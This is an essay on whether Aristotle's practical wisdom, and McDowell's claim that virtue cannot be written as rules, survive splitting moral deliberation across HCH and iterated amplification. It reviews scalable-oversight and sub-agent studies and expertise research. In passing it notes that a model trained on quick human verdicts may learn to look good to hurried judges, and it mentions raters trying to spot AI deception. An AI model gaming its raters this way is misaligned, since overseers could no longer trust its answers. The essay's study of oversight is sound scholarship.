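# Whether practical wisdom survives being split up: the uncodifiability of moral perception and amplified ethics

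## Amplified moral deliberation and the question it raises

Practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*, is the ability, gained by experience, to see and choose the right action in a particular situation. Philosophers who follow him on this point often compare it to perception. A wise person sees which feature of a situation to act on and acts, usually without deriving anything from a principle. Some go further and say that the ability is uncodifiable, meaning that no set of rules a person could state, applied mechanically, would always match the wise person's judgement.

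Amplification is a much newer idea, from research on AI safety. It means making a deliberator more capable by letting it hand subquestions to copies of itself or to assistants. Each helper answers its subquestion in a limited time, and whoever asked combines the answers. Supporters hope that a large enough group working this way would judge better than any single member could, on moral questions as well as technical ones.

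If good moral judgement is a trained way of seeing that no one can state as a procedure, it is unclear whether that judgement survives when many deliberators share the work, each with little time and only part of the case. It may survive, because every helper is a copy of the same wise person and has the same trained perception. But each helper may also see too little of the situation to use that perception.

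### Humans consulting HCH

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), described the purest form of the idea in January 2016 and reposted the definition on the forum LessWrong in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018).

Christiano imagines a person, Hugh, with a machine that answers questions by perfectly imitating what Hugh himself would say. Such a machine would be of little use to Hugh, since it would only give him his own opinions sooner. Christiano therefore supposes that the imitated Hugh can consult the machine too. When the real Hugh types in a question, the reply is what he would have said after consulting the machine, and the answers he would have received in that consultation are produced in the same way. Christiano called this recursive process HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

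The definition produces a tree of deliberators, or nodes, each with its own question and its own limited time. Hugh is at the top with the original question. Below him is a copy of Hugh for each subquestion he asks, and below each copy are further copies for the subquestions it asks. Questions pass down the tree and answers pass back up. Some versions also limit how much text a node may read, which matters a good deal for skills that nobody can put into words.

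One reader of the post, Richard Kennaway, asked how the recursion stops. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect imitation of Hugh will do the same, and no one ever answers the question. Another reader, Vaniver, replied that it depends on Hugh's habits. A sensible Hugh answers whatever he can and splits a question only when it is too complicated for him, and a node that gets stuck can report upwards that it made no progress. The recursion then stops as long as the subquestions keep getting easier. Christiano conceded that when questions can lead back to themselves, the definition no longer picks out a single answer, and someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

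A third commenter, Rafael Harth, pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes that differ in which human is copied and how long each copy has to think. Both are directly relevant to moral judgement.

Christiano's best case is that practical versions of HCH would match the person's own enlightened judgement, but he adds a condition in brackets: "At least when the human is suitably prudent and wise." Prudence is the old English translation of *phronesis*, though Christiano probably meant no more than caution and good sense. Either way, the scheme starts with a wise person. Nobody proposes that the tree will produce wisdom from foolish nodes, so the question is whether that person's wisdom stays intact when the deliberation is split up.

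Christiano was more specific about time in an earlier post, *Implementing our considered judgment*, which gives each deliberator a few days per question. He granted that a few seconds would not be enough, and that a 4-year-old with the same apparatus would produce views on political economy no better than the child's immediate reaction. He hoped that an adult with a few days is past some threshold that the child is not, because the adult knows to ask things like "How should I approach this question?" and has time to take in the answers. He thought there was a good chance of this, but said that if there is no such threshold, the child's failure is evidence that the adult will fail too. The threshold looks most plausible for chess, which he uses as an example, since a player can reduce "does White win?" to the same question about each position one move later. It is less obvious for moral perception.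 An adult can ask a copy "what have I overlooked?", but the copy has the asker's blind spots and knows about the situation only what the asker thought to write down.

The commenter cousin_it proposed a tree in which each person thinks for one day and asks ten questions, continuing for ten levels, which adds up to about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of thinking. Christiano guessed that this might take a group from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass around pointers to material without reading it all, though he added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus.

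That objection is a good one, but it applies only partly to ethics. A node that has never studied calculus must learn it within its one day and then lose the skill, whereas a copy of a wise person already has the moral skill from a lifetime of training. But the copy lacks the time to exercise that skill and sees only part of the case.

HCH is an idealisation that nobody could build. It needs an unlimited supply of copies of one person and, as Harth noted, it needs time to stop for each person who asks a question until everyone below them has finished. It is useful as a target for systems that engineers might train.

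### Amplification and distillation

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the best-known method for approximating it, which alternates between two steps.

In the amplification step, a human H answers a question with the help of several copies of a machine-learning model X. H asks X a subquestion that would help, reads the answer, asks another, and after a fixed number of rounds writes a final answer. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a collection of servers and routers. The human splits the task into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those two kinds of attack might interact. Each part breaks down further, until someone only has to say whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. A split into servers and routers alone would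 have left out the interaction, which is included only because the person doing the splitting saw that it mattered.

In the distillation step, the developers train X to give, directly and quickly, the answers that H and the copies of X reached slowly together. The improved X then becomes H's assistant, and the cycle repeats. At the start X answers at random, so H ignores it and answers the easy questions alone. Once X has learned those answers, H can split slightly harder questions into easy ones, X learns the results, and so on. If all goes well, the final model approximates what an enormous team of copies of H would have said. Christiano and colleagues' method requires only that the assistants help a little in each round, even if dividing the work is inefficient.

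Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compares it to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go. AlphaGo Zero had a fast network that guessed good moves and a slow search that used those guesses to find better ones. Its developers trained the network to predict what the search would choose, which made the next search stronger. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* gives a figure of 1,600 search steps per move. The comparison explains the loop well, but moral questions have no equivalent of winning a game. Christiano and colleagues say that in amplification, the standard for a good answer exists only in how the human splits questions and combines the replies.

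Distillation also complicates the worry about splitting, because the trained model does not contain the tree. Christiano and colleagues expect that the model may learn to treat a problem holistically, and they accept that dividing an interesting problem into independent pieces can be much less efficient than considering it whole. A defender can therefore say that the finished model considers the whole case at once. But the model learned what to say from the tree's answers. If no node noticed that a remark was cruel, no answer in the training data depends on its cruelty, and it is hard to see how the model would have learned to notice it, unless it had already learned to elsewhere.

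The 2018 experiments do not help settle this. They covered five toy problems, such as working out the result of repeating the same scrambling of 64 items many times, and a hand-written program stood in for the human. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, which shows that the loop can be stable when a correct way of splitting exists. The paper states that the results do not show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks. Cotra's summary adds that the scheme also seems to need distillation to preserve the important aspects of what the human values. She wrote that both steps relied on capabilities that did not yet exist.

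### Why use it for moral questions

Christiano's interest in the tree was moral, in a broad sense, from early on. *Implementing our considered judgment* begins with the wish for a function that returns the right answer to any question. With that function, one could build a machine that asks it "What should the machine do?" and then does it. Since nobody has such a function, Christiano proposed using the answer a person would reach after days of work with access to an oracle that gives that person's equally considered answer to any other question. When consulting the oracle no longer changes the answers, the person has reached what philosophers call a reflective equilibrium, in which further reflection doesn't change one's views. HCH is a compact version of the same idea, which Christiano offered as the best precise specification he knew of "a human's enlightened judgment".

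The precision is a large part of the appeal. Many people would like an AI system to follow what they would want on full reflection, but it is very hard to define that in a form an engineer could aim at. A system trained instead on quick human verdicts may learn merely to look good to hurried judges, which is a known defect of that method.

Amplification is also attractive because it does not require anyone to write morality down. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. Copies of the model can estimate costs, forecast ridership and work out which groups each design would serve badly. Someone must still decide how to weigh those findings and which risks are acceptable, and the paper calls these value judgements. The human makes them case by case, and the hope is that the model will learn to make them too. So the claim that moral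 judgement is uncodifiable does not by itself refute amplification, because the scheme copies a judge without stating the rules. The difficulty is that the task is split up, so the person who weighs costs against badly served groups is weighing reports about them, and has perhaps never looked at either.

Christiano's post says that HCH has plenty of problems, and another version, which survives as Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, calls it "a pretty problematic model" with few competitors. He also thought that if Hugh were more guarded and trusted fewer of the answers he got back, the system would be less capable but more likely to reflect Hugh's interests. He left open whether a prudent person could achieve both aims.

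### What remains of the scheme in practice

Researchers still study the problem behind amplification, which is how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. It is now called scalable oversight, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have language models do research on it. The full method of alternating amplification and distillation, with a human at the centre, is much harder to find in current practice than two of its parts.

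One part is the division of labour among copies of a model. *MS-Eval* (2026) describes a pattern that common programming tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor support, in which a main agent splits a task among sub-agents. Each sub-agent works in an isolated context, with its own instructions and a restricted set of tools, and returns a result. This looks a lot like the top of an HCH tree, though the people who build such systems mostly want speed and the capacity for long tasks, not wisdom.

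The results are mixed even on those terms. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, mapped the dependencies between the steps of long tasks and looked for links whose removal would split the network into independent pieces. Sub-agents tended to help when the pieces were loosely connected. When the steps depended heavily on one another, a single agent often did better, and adding more agents or levels did not reliably help. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a planner-and-executor pair and found that the pair had a modest benefit on weaker models, which shrank as the models improved. For one model, the pair cost $0.80 per task and the single agent $0.56. None of these tasks is moral, but Christiano's guess about general relativity relied on depth, and depth does not obviously help here.

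The other surviving part is breaking up tasks for human supervisors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a language model split hard questions into subtasks and answered them. People then filled in the subtasks on which the model's confidence was low, and the model assembled a final answer. Human accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual search questions. It did not rise on three sets of deception problems, where the rater must judge whether someone in an exchange is being deceptive. The researchers suspect that the subtasks covered what the conversation was about but not whether the AI was deceiving anyone.

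That finding is the closest this literature comes to the philosophers' worry. Spotting deception is not a moral judgement, but it requires interpreting an exchange as a whole. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers gave this kind of help only on the questions where the model was least sure. Their sampling rule leaves about thirty deception items, and their explanation of the result is a guess.

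*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from an overlapping team, used 3,957 items and 416 raters. With subtask help, the accuracy of three-person committees rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on the questions that the comparison model got wrong, where a human is most needed, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Splitting the questions may not have caused this drop. On one of the datasets the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its answers, and people who review a machine's answers tend to accept them. The researchers also caution that their comparisons do not establish cause. A defender of amplification can fairly object that in both studies the model chose how to divide the question, whereas in Christiano's scheme the wise person does.

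For tasks that do not break up easily, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides the supervisors by expertise and leaves the task whole. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of ways to get more out of language models by dividing their work, notes that a fixed, human-designed breakdown suits tasks with known processes and clear control flow, such as software development. Philosophers dispute whether moral judgement has a known process.

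Aristotle held that practical wisdom grows out of long experience with particular cases, so it matters a great deal who Hugh is and how he learned to judge well. John McDowell argued that no set of rules can fully capture a virtuous person's judgement. If he is right, better written instructions cannot fully make up for what a node does not see. Iris Murdoch thought moral work lies in attention, a patient, just and loving look at a particular person, and a node with an hour and one subquestion may be unable to give anyone that attention.

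## Practical wisdom in Aristotle

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks what a good human life is and how people come to live one. The work probably began as lecture notes in the fourth century BC. The sixth of its ten books covers practical wisdom, but Aristotle raises the need for it earlier, when he explains why he cannot simply tell his audience what to do. Scholars cite passages by the page, column and line of the standard Greek edition, so 1094b11 is line 11 of the second column on page 1094.

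### Why ethics cannot be exact

Aristotle warns his listeners not to expect the precision of mathematics in ethics (I.3, 1094b11–27). Good things vary too much in their effects. Both wealth and courage, for example, have ruined some people. General statements about what is good therefore hold only for the most part, and so do conclusions that rest on them. He adds that it is as foolish to demand proofs from an orator as to accept plausible arguments from a mathematician. The imprecision comes from the subject, so a longer or more careful inquiry would not remove it.

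Aristotle goes further in the second book (II.2, 1104a1–10). He says that the general account of conduct is rough, and that an account of particular cases is rougher still, because no craft or set of instructions covers them. People have to work out for themselves what suits the occasion, as doctors and navigators do. The comparison leaves room for general knowledge, since medicine and navigation are full of it. A ship's pilot uses what he knows about tides, but he also has to look at the water.

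Aristotle's example of a trainer shows the difficulty (II.6, 1106a36–b7). If ten pounds of food is too much for an athlete and two pounds is too little, it doesn't follow that the trainer should order six. Six pounds may be too little for Milo, a famous wrestler, and too much for a beginner. Virtue likewise aims at a middle point that depends on the person and the occasion. Anyone can get angry or give away money, but it is hard to do so with the right person, to the right extent, at the right time, for the right reason and in the right way (II.9, 1109a26–29).

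Aristotle thinks it is hard to settle by reasoning how far someone can miss the mean before they deserve blame, because such things depend on particular facts, and in W. D. Ross's translation "the decision rests with perception" (1109b20–23). Readers who put perception at the centre of his ethics rely heavily on this sentence, but taken alone it is about a question of degree. Shortly before it, he gives general advice to steer away from the worse extreme, to notice which mistake you are prone to and lean the other way, as people do when they straighten bent timber, and to be suspicious of pleasure (1109a30–b12).

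The best-known image, a lead ruler, comes from Aristotle's discussion of equity, the kind of justice that corrects a law where it goes wrong (V.10, 1137b11–32). Legislators have to write in general terms, and on some matters no general statement is right in every case. An equitable judge decides such a case as the legislator would have if he had been there. Aristotle compares this flexibility to the lead ruler that builders used for mouldings on Lesbos, which "adapts itself to the shape of the stone". He was writing about decrees, which settle matters that no law covers, but readers often apply the image to moral judgement as a whole. It does not clearly favour perception over principle, because a lead ruler is still a ruler and an equitable judge still considers what the law was for. But the lead takes its shape from contact with the stone, and a builder with only a written description of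 the stone would have to guess its shape.

### Knowledge, craft and cleverness

Aristotle opens Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics* by saying that the advice to act as the right rule prescribes is true, but about as useful as telling a patient to take whatever the art of medicine prescribes (VI.1, 1138b25–32). To give a more useful account, he lists five states in which the soul reaches truth: craft, scientific knowledge, practical wisdom, philosophic wisdom and intuitive reason (VI.3, 1139b15–17). He defines practical wisdom as "a true and reasoned state of capacity to act" with regard to what is good or bad for human beings (VI.5, 1140b4–6). His model is the Athenian statesman Pericles, because people like him can see what is good for themselves and for others.

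Aristotle limits scientific knowledge to things that cannot be otherwise, which a teacher can demonstrate from first principles. Nobody deliberates about such things, since deliberating can't change them. Philosophic wisdom combines this knowledge with a grasp of the first principles themselves, and it concerns the highest objects. Aristotle reports that people said the early philosophers Thales and Anaxagoras had philosophic but not practical wisdom, because they did not know what was to their own advantage (VI.7, 1141b3–8).

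The difference from craft is less obvious, because craft also deals with things that could be otherwise. A craft aims at a product, such as a house, whereas action aims only at acting well (1140b6–7). Deliberate mistakes therefore count differently. A music teacher who plays a wrong note on purpose to test a pupil is a better musician than one who plays it by accident, but someone who acts unjustly on purpose is worse than someone who does so by mistake (1140b22–24). This is a reason for some care when modern writers call practical wisdom a skill. Practice develops both, but a person can keep a skill while choosing to use it badly. Aristotle does not allow that of practical wisdom, because part of having it is wanting the right things.

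Practical wisdom requires wanting the right things, but cleverness does not. Cleverness is the ability to find and take the steps to whatever goal someone has set, and it deserves praise or blame depending on the goal (VI.12, 1144a23–29). A practically wise person needs cleverness, but so does a successful swindler, who may be excellent at reading faces and predicting what people will do. This makes wisdom hard to test for, because those skills are much easier to measure than wanting the right things.

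### Experience, deliberation and character

Aristotle observes that young people can become good at geometry and mathematics, but nobody thinks they can become practically wise (VI.8, 1142a11–20). Practical wisdom deals with particulars as well as general truths, and people become familiar with particulars through experience, which takes time. Mathematics works with abstractions, which a clever boy can grasp. In other subjects the starting points come from experience, so a young person can recite them without really believing them.

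Aristotle makes a similar point about diet (VI.7, 1141b16–22). Someone who knows that light meats are easy to digest, but not which meats are light, is less likely to make anyone healthy than someone who knows only that chicken is good for you. He thinks it is best to have both kinds of knowledge, but if a person can have only one, he recommends knowledge of particulars.

Aristotle compares the perception involved in practical wisdom to recognising that a particular figure is a triangle, rather than to seeing colours or hearing sounds (1142a25–30). A moral example would be recognising that a joke at dinner is a humiliation, which some people at the table miss even though everyone hears the same words. This is why he advises people to listen to the unproved opinions of old, experienced or wise people as seriously as they listen to proofs, since "experience has given them an eye" (VI.11, 1143b11–14).

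Aristotle thinks practical wisdom requires deliberation as well as perception. He distinguishes good deliberation from skill at guessing, which is quick and involves no reasoning, and he cites a saying that people should deliberate slowly but act quickly on their conclusions (VI.9, 1142b2–5). In his view, someone who reaches the right conclusion through a false step has not deliberated well (1142b22–26), so matching a wise person's verdicts would not be enough to make anyone wise.

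Aristotle describes deliberation as working back from a goal (Nicomachean Ethics III.3, 1112b11–1113a2). A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, but considers what would bring healing about, then what would bring that about, until he reaches something he can do now. Aristotle compares this to the way a geometer analyses a construction. Perception comes in where the analysis ends. We look to see whether this is bread and whether it has baked properly, and a person who deliberated about everything would never finish. Richard Kennaway likewise worried that the questions in HCH might never stop, and on Aristotle's account they stop when somebody looks. Aristotle also accepts consulting others, noting that people bring in advisers on important matters when they do not trust themselves to decide (1112b10–11).

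Practical wisdom also involves general truths. Aristotle says that deliberation can go wrong about the general truth or about the particular, for instance by missing that all heavy water is bad or that this water is heavy (1142a20–23). He even accepts some rules without exceptions, holding that there is no right time or way to commit adultery, theft or murder (II.6, 1107a8–17). These rules help less than they seem to, because "murder" already means a wrongful killing, and someone still has to see which killings are wrongful.

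In the last chapters of Book VI, Aristotle connects practical wisdom to character. Virtue of character gives a person the right goal, and practical wisdom finds what leads to it (VI.12, 1144a6–9). Vice makes people wrong about what is worth pursuing, which distorts their judgement from the start (1144a34–36). A mean person, for example, can know all the relevant facts about a friend in difficulty and still not see them as a reason to help. Good impulses without wisdom also do harm, just as a strong man who cannot see falls heavily (1144b8–12). Aristotle concludes that nobody can be fully good without practical wisdom, or practically wise without virtue of character (VI.13, 1144b30–32).

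Upbringing explains how a person can acquire wisdom and good character even though each seems to require the other first. Children do just and brave things because adults tell them to, long before they understand why, and the habit gradually shapes what they want and what they notice (II.1, 1103a31–b25). Wisdom and character then grow together over many years. A copy in Christiano's tree would inherit the wisdom and character formed in those years but could add almost nothing to them.

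### Perception or principles

Modern readers disagree about how much of this depends on perception. In his work on Aristotle in the 1970s, David Wiggins pointed out that people often start from a vague goal, such as being a good friend, and that most of deliberation is seeing what would count as achieving it in the situation at hand. Any situation has endless features, and no rule picks out the ones that matter. Wiggins called the ability to pick them out situational appreciation. He thought the wisest person brings the greatest number of relevant concerns to bear on a case, as far as its importance warrants.

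Martha Nussbaum gave particular judgements priority over rules. On her reading, Aristotle treats moral rules as summaries of good decisions that wise people have made. These rules are useful for teaching, for emergencies and for people who might otherwise be biased, but they get their authority from the decisions and should give way when a new case shows they are wrong. She compares the wise person to an improvising actor, who has no script and so must pay closer attention to the other actors, but must also stay faithful to the character and the story so far. John McDowell went furthest, arguing that no set of rules could capture what a virtuous person knows.

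Terence Irwin disagrees. His *Ethics as an inexact science* (2000) starts from the same warning about precision and considers what it means for a moral truth to hold "usually". The word could report a frequency, as in "it usually rains in November". Or it could describe a natural norm, as in "acorns grow into oaks", which is true of acorns even though most of them rot or are eaten. Irwin considers wealth, which is usually good but not good for everyone in every situation. If "usually" only reports a frequency, the generalisation is a rough summary of cases, much as Nussbaum thinks. If it describes a norm, the principle helps explain why wealth is good, and the people whom wealth ruined are exceptions that need an explanation.

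Irwin also takes Aristotle to say in the first book that general principles are inexact, and to add in the second that applying them to particulars brings further inexactness. Principles can be true and fundamental even if people need perception to apply them. So Irwin does not think these passages make Aristotle a particularist, meaning someone who holds that moral judgement does not depend on general principles.

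Irwin's account of the structure of Aristotle's theory is more convincing. Aristotle defines the virtues in general terms, accepts exceptionless prohibitions and says the equitable judge should consult the legislator's purpose. But Wiggins and Nussbaum are right that Aristotle does not think principles alone can decide a hard case, and that he trusts experience over theory when they conflict.

Neither reading establishes uncodifiability in the strong sense, that a gap between rule and case must remain however many rules someone adds. Aristotle never argues for this. He says that no craft or set of instructions covers particular cases, but he says this while comparing ethics to medicine and navigation, and people have since written down a great deal about both. The dispute still matters for amplification. On Irwin's reading, a helper that receives sound principles and a good report of the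 facts has much of what it needs. On Nussbaum's, the report is the most likely source of error, because its writer has already decided which facts matter.

### Whether experience produces a reliable eye

All these readers accept that experience can teach people to notice what matters. Aristotle assumes this without testing it. Psychologists have tested a similar idea in other fields, with mixed results.

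Daniel Kahneman, who had long studied the failures of intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein, who had long studied experts whose intuition works, expected to disagree but found in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they mostly agreed. Klein's best-known subjects, commanders of firefighting companies, usually did not compare options. They recognised the kind of fire they were facing, thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out and changed it if they foresaw a problem. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first could not explain how. Researchers questioned the nurses closely about particular cases and found a range of cues, including some that were missing from the medical literature and a few that were the reverse of the signs in adults. The researchers turned these cues into a training course.

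This closely resembles Aristotle's experienced people, including the brief mental rehearsal in place of a pure flash of insight. But Kahneman and Klein hold that such skill develops only under two conditions. The environment must contain regular cues to what is going on or what will happen next, and the person must have a long opportunity to learn them, with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and nursing meet both conditions fairly well, but predicting share prices or distant political events does not, and experience there produces confidence without accuracy. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor was proud of his hunches about which patients would develop typhoid, but he checked them by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands, and so infected the people he had picked out.

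Kahneman and Klein agree that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because skilled and unskilled intuitions feel the same to the person who has them. They report a survey by James Shanteau, who put livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters among the professions with real expertise, and stockbrokers, psychiatrists and court judges among those whose experienced members performed poorly. Court judges are the closest to Aristotle's subject, but Kahneman and Klein do not say which of a judge's tasks Shanteau had in mind, and predicting who will reoffend takes a different ability from passing a fair sentence. Kahneman and Klein think most experts are skilled at some of their tasks and not others, and that people are bad at noticing the limits of their own skill.

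Evidence from formulas is harder to reconcile with trust in the trained eye. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. In each study, experts used information such as test scores, interviews and records to predict how well candidates would do. A formula that applied the same weights to every candidate made predictions from the same information or less. The paper compared both sets of predictions with actual outcomes, using correlations, where 0 means a useless prediction and 1 a perfect one.

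| What they predicted | Samples | Experts | Formula | Formula, strictest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .28 | .44 | .40 |
| Job advancement | 5 | .36 | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | .16 | .31 | .31 |
| University grades | 6 | .48 | .58 | .56 |
| Other academic results | 3 | .46 | .47 | .46 |

The last column estimates how well a formula would predict if someone worked out its weights on one group of people and used them on another. On that estimate, the formula's advantage disappears for job advancement and for academic results other than grades, but the experts never do better on average. For job performance, the formula's correlation is more than 50% higher than the experts' on the main estimate. The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and in many cases had more information than the formula used. They beat the formula in only one of the 25 samples,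 a 1964 study of 38 graduate students in which faculty ratings had a correlation of .74 and the formula .54. The training figures come from only 188 people, and Kuncel and colleagues describe the number of studies as modest.

Inconsistency is much of the explanation. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg worked out how much weight each clinician tended to give each test score, then used those weights to judge new patients. The resulting models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, simply because they applied the same weights every time.

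Kahneman and Klein think that people with enough experience and quick feedback will usually find simple, valid cues, but that statistical analysis is more likely to pick up weak ones. They also mention baseball scouts, who often overlooked important facts about players despite ample practice. Experts seem to be worse, though, at combining evidence. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people collect information well and combine it badly, and they recommend that experts spend their time collecting it. These findings are mainly a reason to doubt trained perception as a way of weighing evidence. Aristotle's perception covers both noticing and weighing, since the wise person notices that the joke was a humiliation and also sees that this matters more than keeping the peace at dinner. In hiring, at least, separating the two tasks can give better results, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who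 wants to split up moral deliberation.

A defender of Aristotle can reply that a hiring formula needs something to predict, such as a supervisor's rating a year later. Kahneman and Klein list "a reliable and measurable criterion" among the conditions for using an algorithm at all, and ethics has no agreed criterion. Nobody can look up, a year later, whether it was right to tell a dying man the truth about his son. An Aristotelian can add that a later result would be the wrong thing to check, because the aim of action is to act well, and a decision can be wise even if it turns out badly. The hiring studies therefore cannot show that a formula would make better moral judgements than a wise person.

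This reply is correct, but it raises a problem for practical wisdom, because the measure that would let a formula learn is also the feedback that would let a person learn. Without it, a person can make the same moral mistake for fifty years and grow steadily more confident. Aristotle, for example, argued in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature, and a lifetime among slaves did not correct him. Most of the people around him whom he would have called wise also took slavery for granted. As a defender can point out, people did eventually see the error, but it took a very long time.

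Moral life gives some feedback. A friend who feels patronised may say so, or stop calling. Most people can hear tension or tiredness in a familiar voice, which Kahneman and Klein use as an everyday example of skilled intuition. There is reasonable evidence that experience teaches people to notice hurt, fear and embarrassment in those they know well, but much weaker evidence that it teaches them to weigh hurt against fairness, or to notice the suffering of people they never meet or have learned to ignore. The swindler can also notice hurt, fear and embarrassment, and by Aristotle's standard that ability alone is only cleverness.

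We can test the consistency of moral judgments without measuring outcomes. If a person answers the same moral question differently on two different days, and nothing relevant has changed, at least one answer is wrong, unless both choices were acceptable. Goldberg's result suggests that experts are often inconsistent in this way. Kuncel and colleagues think that averaging several people's ratings is the most promising remedy, and a large group of copies could average its answers too. That would remove most of the random errors, but not a prejudice that every copy shares.

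The lack of a measure also makes it hard to choose Hugh, the person whom Christiano's scheme would copy. Researchers who study experts at work usually find them by asking their colleagues. But Kahneman and Klein accept this method only where there is also evidence that the colleagues' opinions match real success, as when firefighters say that a fire would not have spread so far under a different captain. Ethics mostly lacks such evidence, so anyone who picked Hugh for his reputation would be relying on people who may have had the same upbringing and may have missed the same things.

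## McDowell's argument that virtue cannot be written down as rules

John McDowell tried to supply the argument that Aristotle did not give, that a code will fall short of good judgement however many rules people add to it. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, aims to explain right conduct "from the inside out", which means starting with how a virtuous person sees a situation and not with principles that anyone could apply. His argument has five steps:

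1. A kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, and what a reliable sensitivity gives a person is knowledge.
2. If that knowledge were a set of principles, someone could deduce each of the person's right judgements from a principle and a fact about the situation.
3. However subtle the principles, cases turn up in which applying them mechanically strikes the person as wrong.
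4. People insist that there must be a code anyway because they picture rule-following as the working of a mechanism, and Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who is told to add 2 undermines that picture.
5. So a person can go on in the same way from case to case, rationally and consistently, without a formula.

McDowell bases his conclusion that virtue is uncodifiable on cases in which a code goes wrong. He uses Wittgenstein's example to answer people who think there must be a code because moral judgement would otherwise be irrational. One standard objection to McDowell confuses these two parts of his argument.

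### Kindness as knowledge

A lioness defends her cubs by instinct, so people call her brave only as a courtesy. A kind person acts for a reason, which is that the situation calls for it, and so must be aware each time that it does. Because kind people get this right reliably, McDowell calls their awareness knowledge, and he calls the ability behind it "a sort of perceptual capacity". They can see something as the thing to do without having the concept of kindness, and a more articulate observer can later classify their actions as kind or fair.

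McDowell then argues that this sensitivity is the virtue itself. Someone who comforts a neighbour to gain a good reputation is not acting out of kindness, so in a kind person, seeing what the situation requires must be the whole reason for acting. He also thinks that nobody can fully have one virtue without the others, since a kind person must be able to tell when one person's rights matter more than another's feelings.

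An obvious objection to identifying virtue with knowledge is that two people could see exactly the same thing and only one of them act on it. McDowell borrows Aristotle's reply that the person who fails to act does not quite see the same thing, because a contrary desire has clouded their view. This reply is hard to test, since he can explain every failure to act in the same way, and he claims only to have shown that the identification deserves a hearing. His argument about codes does not depend on this reply, because someone who thinks that kindness is perception plus a separate motive can still ask whether anybody could write the perception down.

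The word "reliable" is a bigger difficulty, because McDowell begins with a person who can be relied on to behave kindly and doesn't say how anyone could tell that a particular person is like this. Kahneman and Klein found that experience produces reliable intuition only where people get clear feedback, and moral life gives rather little. Following Iris Murdoch, McDowell says that selfish fantasy distorts our vision, and he adds that people who are aware of this will not be confident that they have got things right. But he denies that anyone could demonstrate the rationality of virtue from outside the practice, so he has no independent check to offer. His first premise is best read as a conditional. If someone does reliably see what situations require, that person knows something, and it makes sense to ask whether the knowledge could be put into a code.

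### From knowledge to principles

When someone knows how to act, we tend to assume that what they know can be stated, if not by them then by somebody cleverer. A right judgement would then have the form of a deduction. "One should comfort friends who are in trouble" and "this friend is in trouble" together yield "I should comfort this friend." With enough such principles, a person with no virtue could work out what a virtuous person would do.

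McDowell's second premise treats principles only as the starting points of deductions. Wallace (1991), in *Virtue, Reason, and Principle*, objects that few serious defenders of principles see them this way. His main example is Kant, whose supreme principle requires people to act only on policies that they could will as laws for everyone. It takes thought to identify the policy behind one's own action and to carry out a good policy in a particular situation. Someone may accept a principle that requires helpfulness and still lack the judgement and imagination to see what would really help a proud old man who has just lost his driving licence. For Wallace, a virtuous person's knowledge could therefore consist of principles together with skill in applying them, a possibility that McDowell's premise leaves out.

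Wallace also thinks that the phrase "conception of how to live" makes McDowell's position look stronger than it is. A formula probably could not specify a whole valuable life, including which friends to have and what work to do. But moral principles on the Kantian model only limit how people may pursue the lives they choose. McDowell would need a separate argument that these limits cannot be written down, and Wallace finds none in McDowell's work.

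Principles can also be true without being much use for making decisions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever, who defend moral principles, distinguish standards from guides. A standard explains why actions are right or wrong, and a guide helps people decide what to do. "Buy low and sell high" explains success on the stock market, but an investor needs something more like "have a diversified portfolio". Many utilitarians treat maximising happiness as a standard and expect people to live by ordinary rules of thumb. Even if every attempt to apply a code mechanically goes wrong somewhere, there could still be a correct standard that nobody can use in time to make a decision. So McDowell's argument rules out, at most, a code that people could apply without judgement.

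### Whether a longer code would work

McDowell says that however carefully people tried to reduce their view of virtue to rules, cases would turn up in which the rules gave an answer that struck them as wrong. This could happen without their changing their minds, because on his account "one's mind on the matter was not susceptible of capture in any universal formula."

McDowell gives surprisingly little support for his claim that virtue cannot be codified. He says it should seem quite implausible "to an unprejudiced eye" that an adult moral outlook could be codified, and he refers to Aristotle's remarks on equity and on generalisations that hold for the most part. Readers who have tried to write rules for a school or a family will probably agree with him. But a record of failed codes doesn't show that every longer code will fail. The record is just as consistent with Irwin's reading of Aristotle,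 on which an exception needs an explanation but doesn't refute the principle. On this passage alone, Wallace is right to conclude that McDowell has given no reason for general scepticism about principles.

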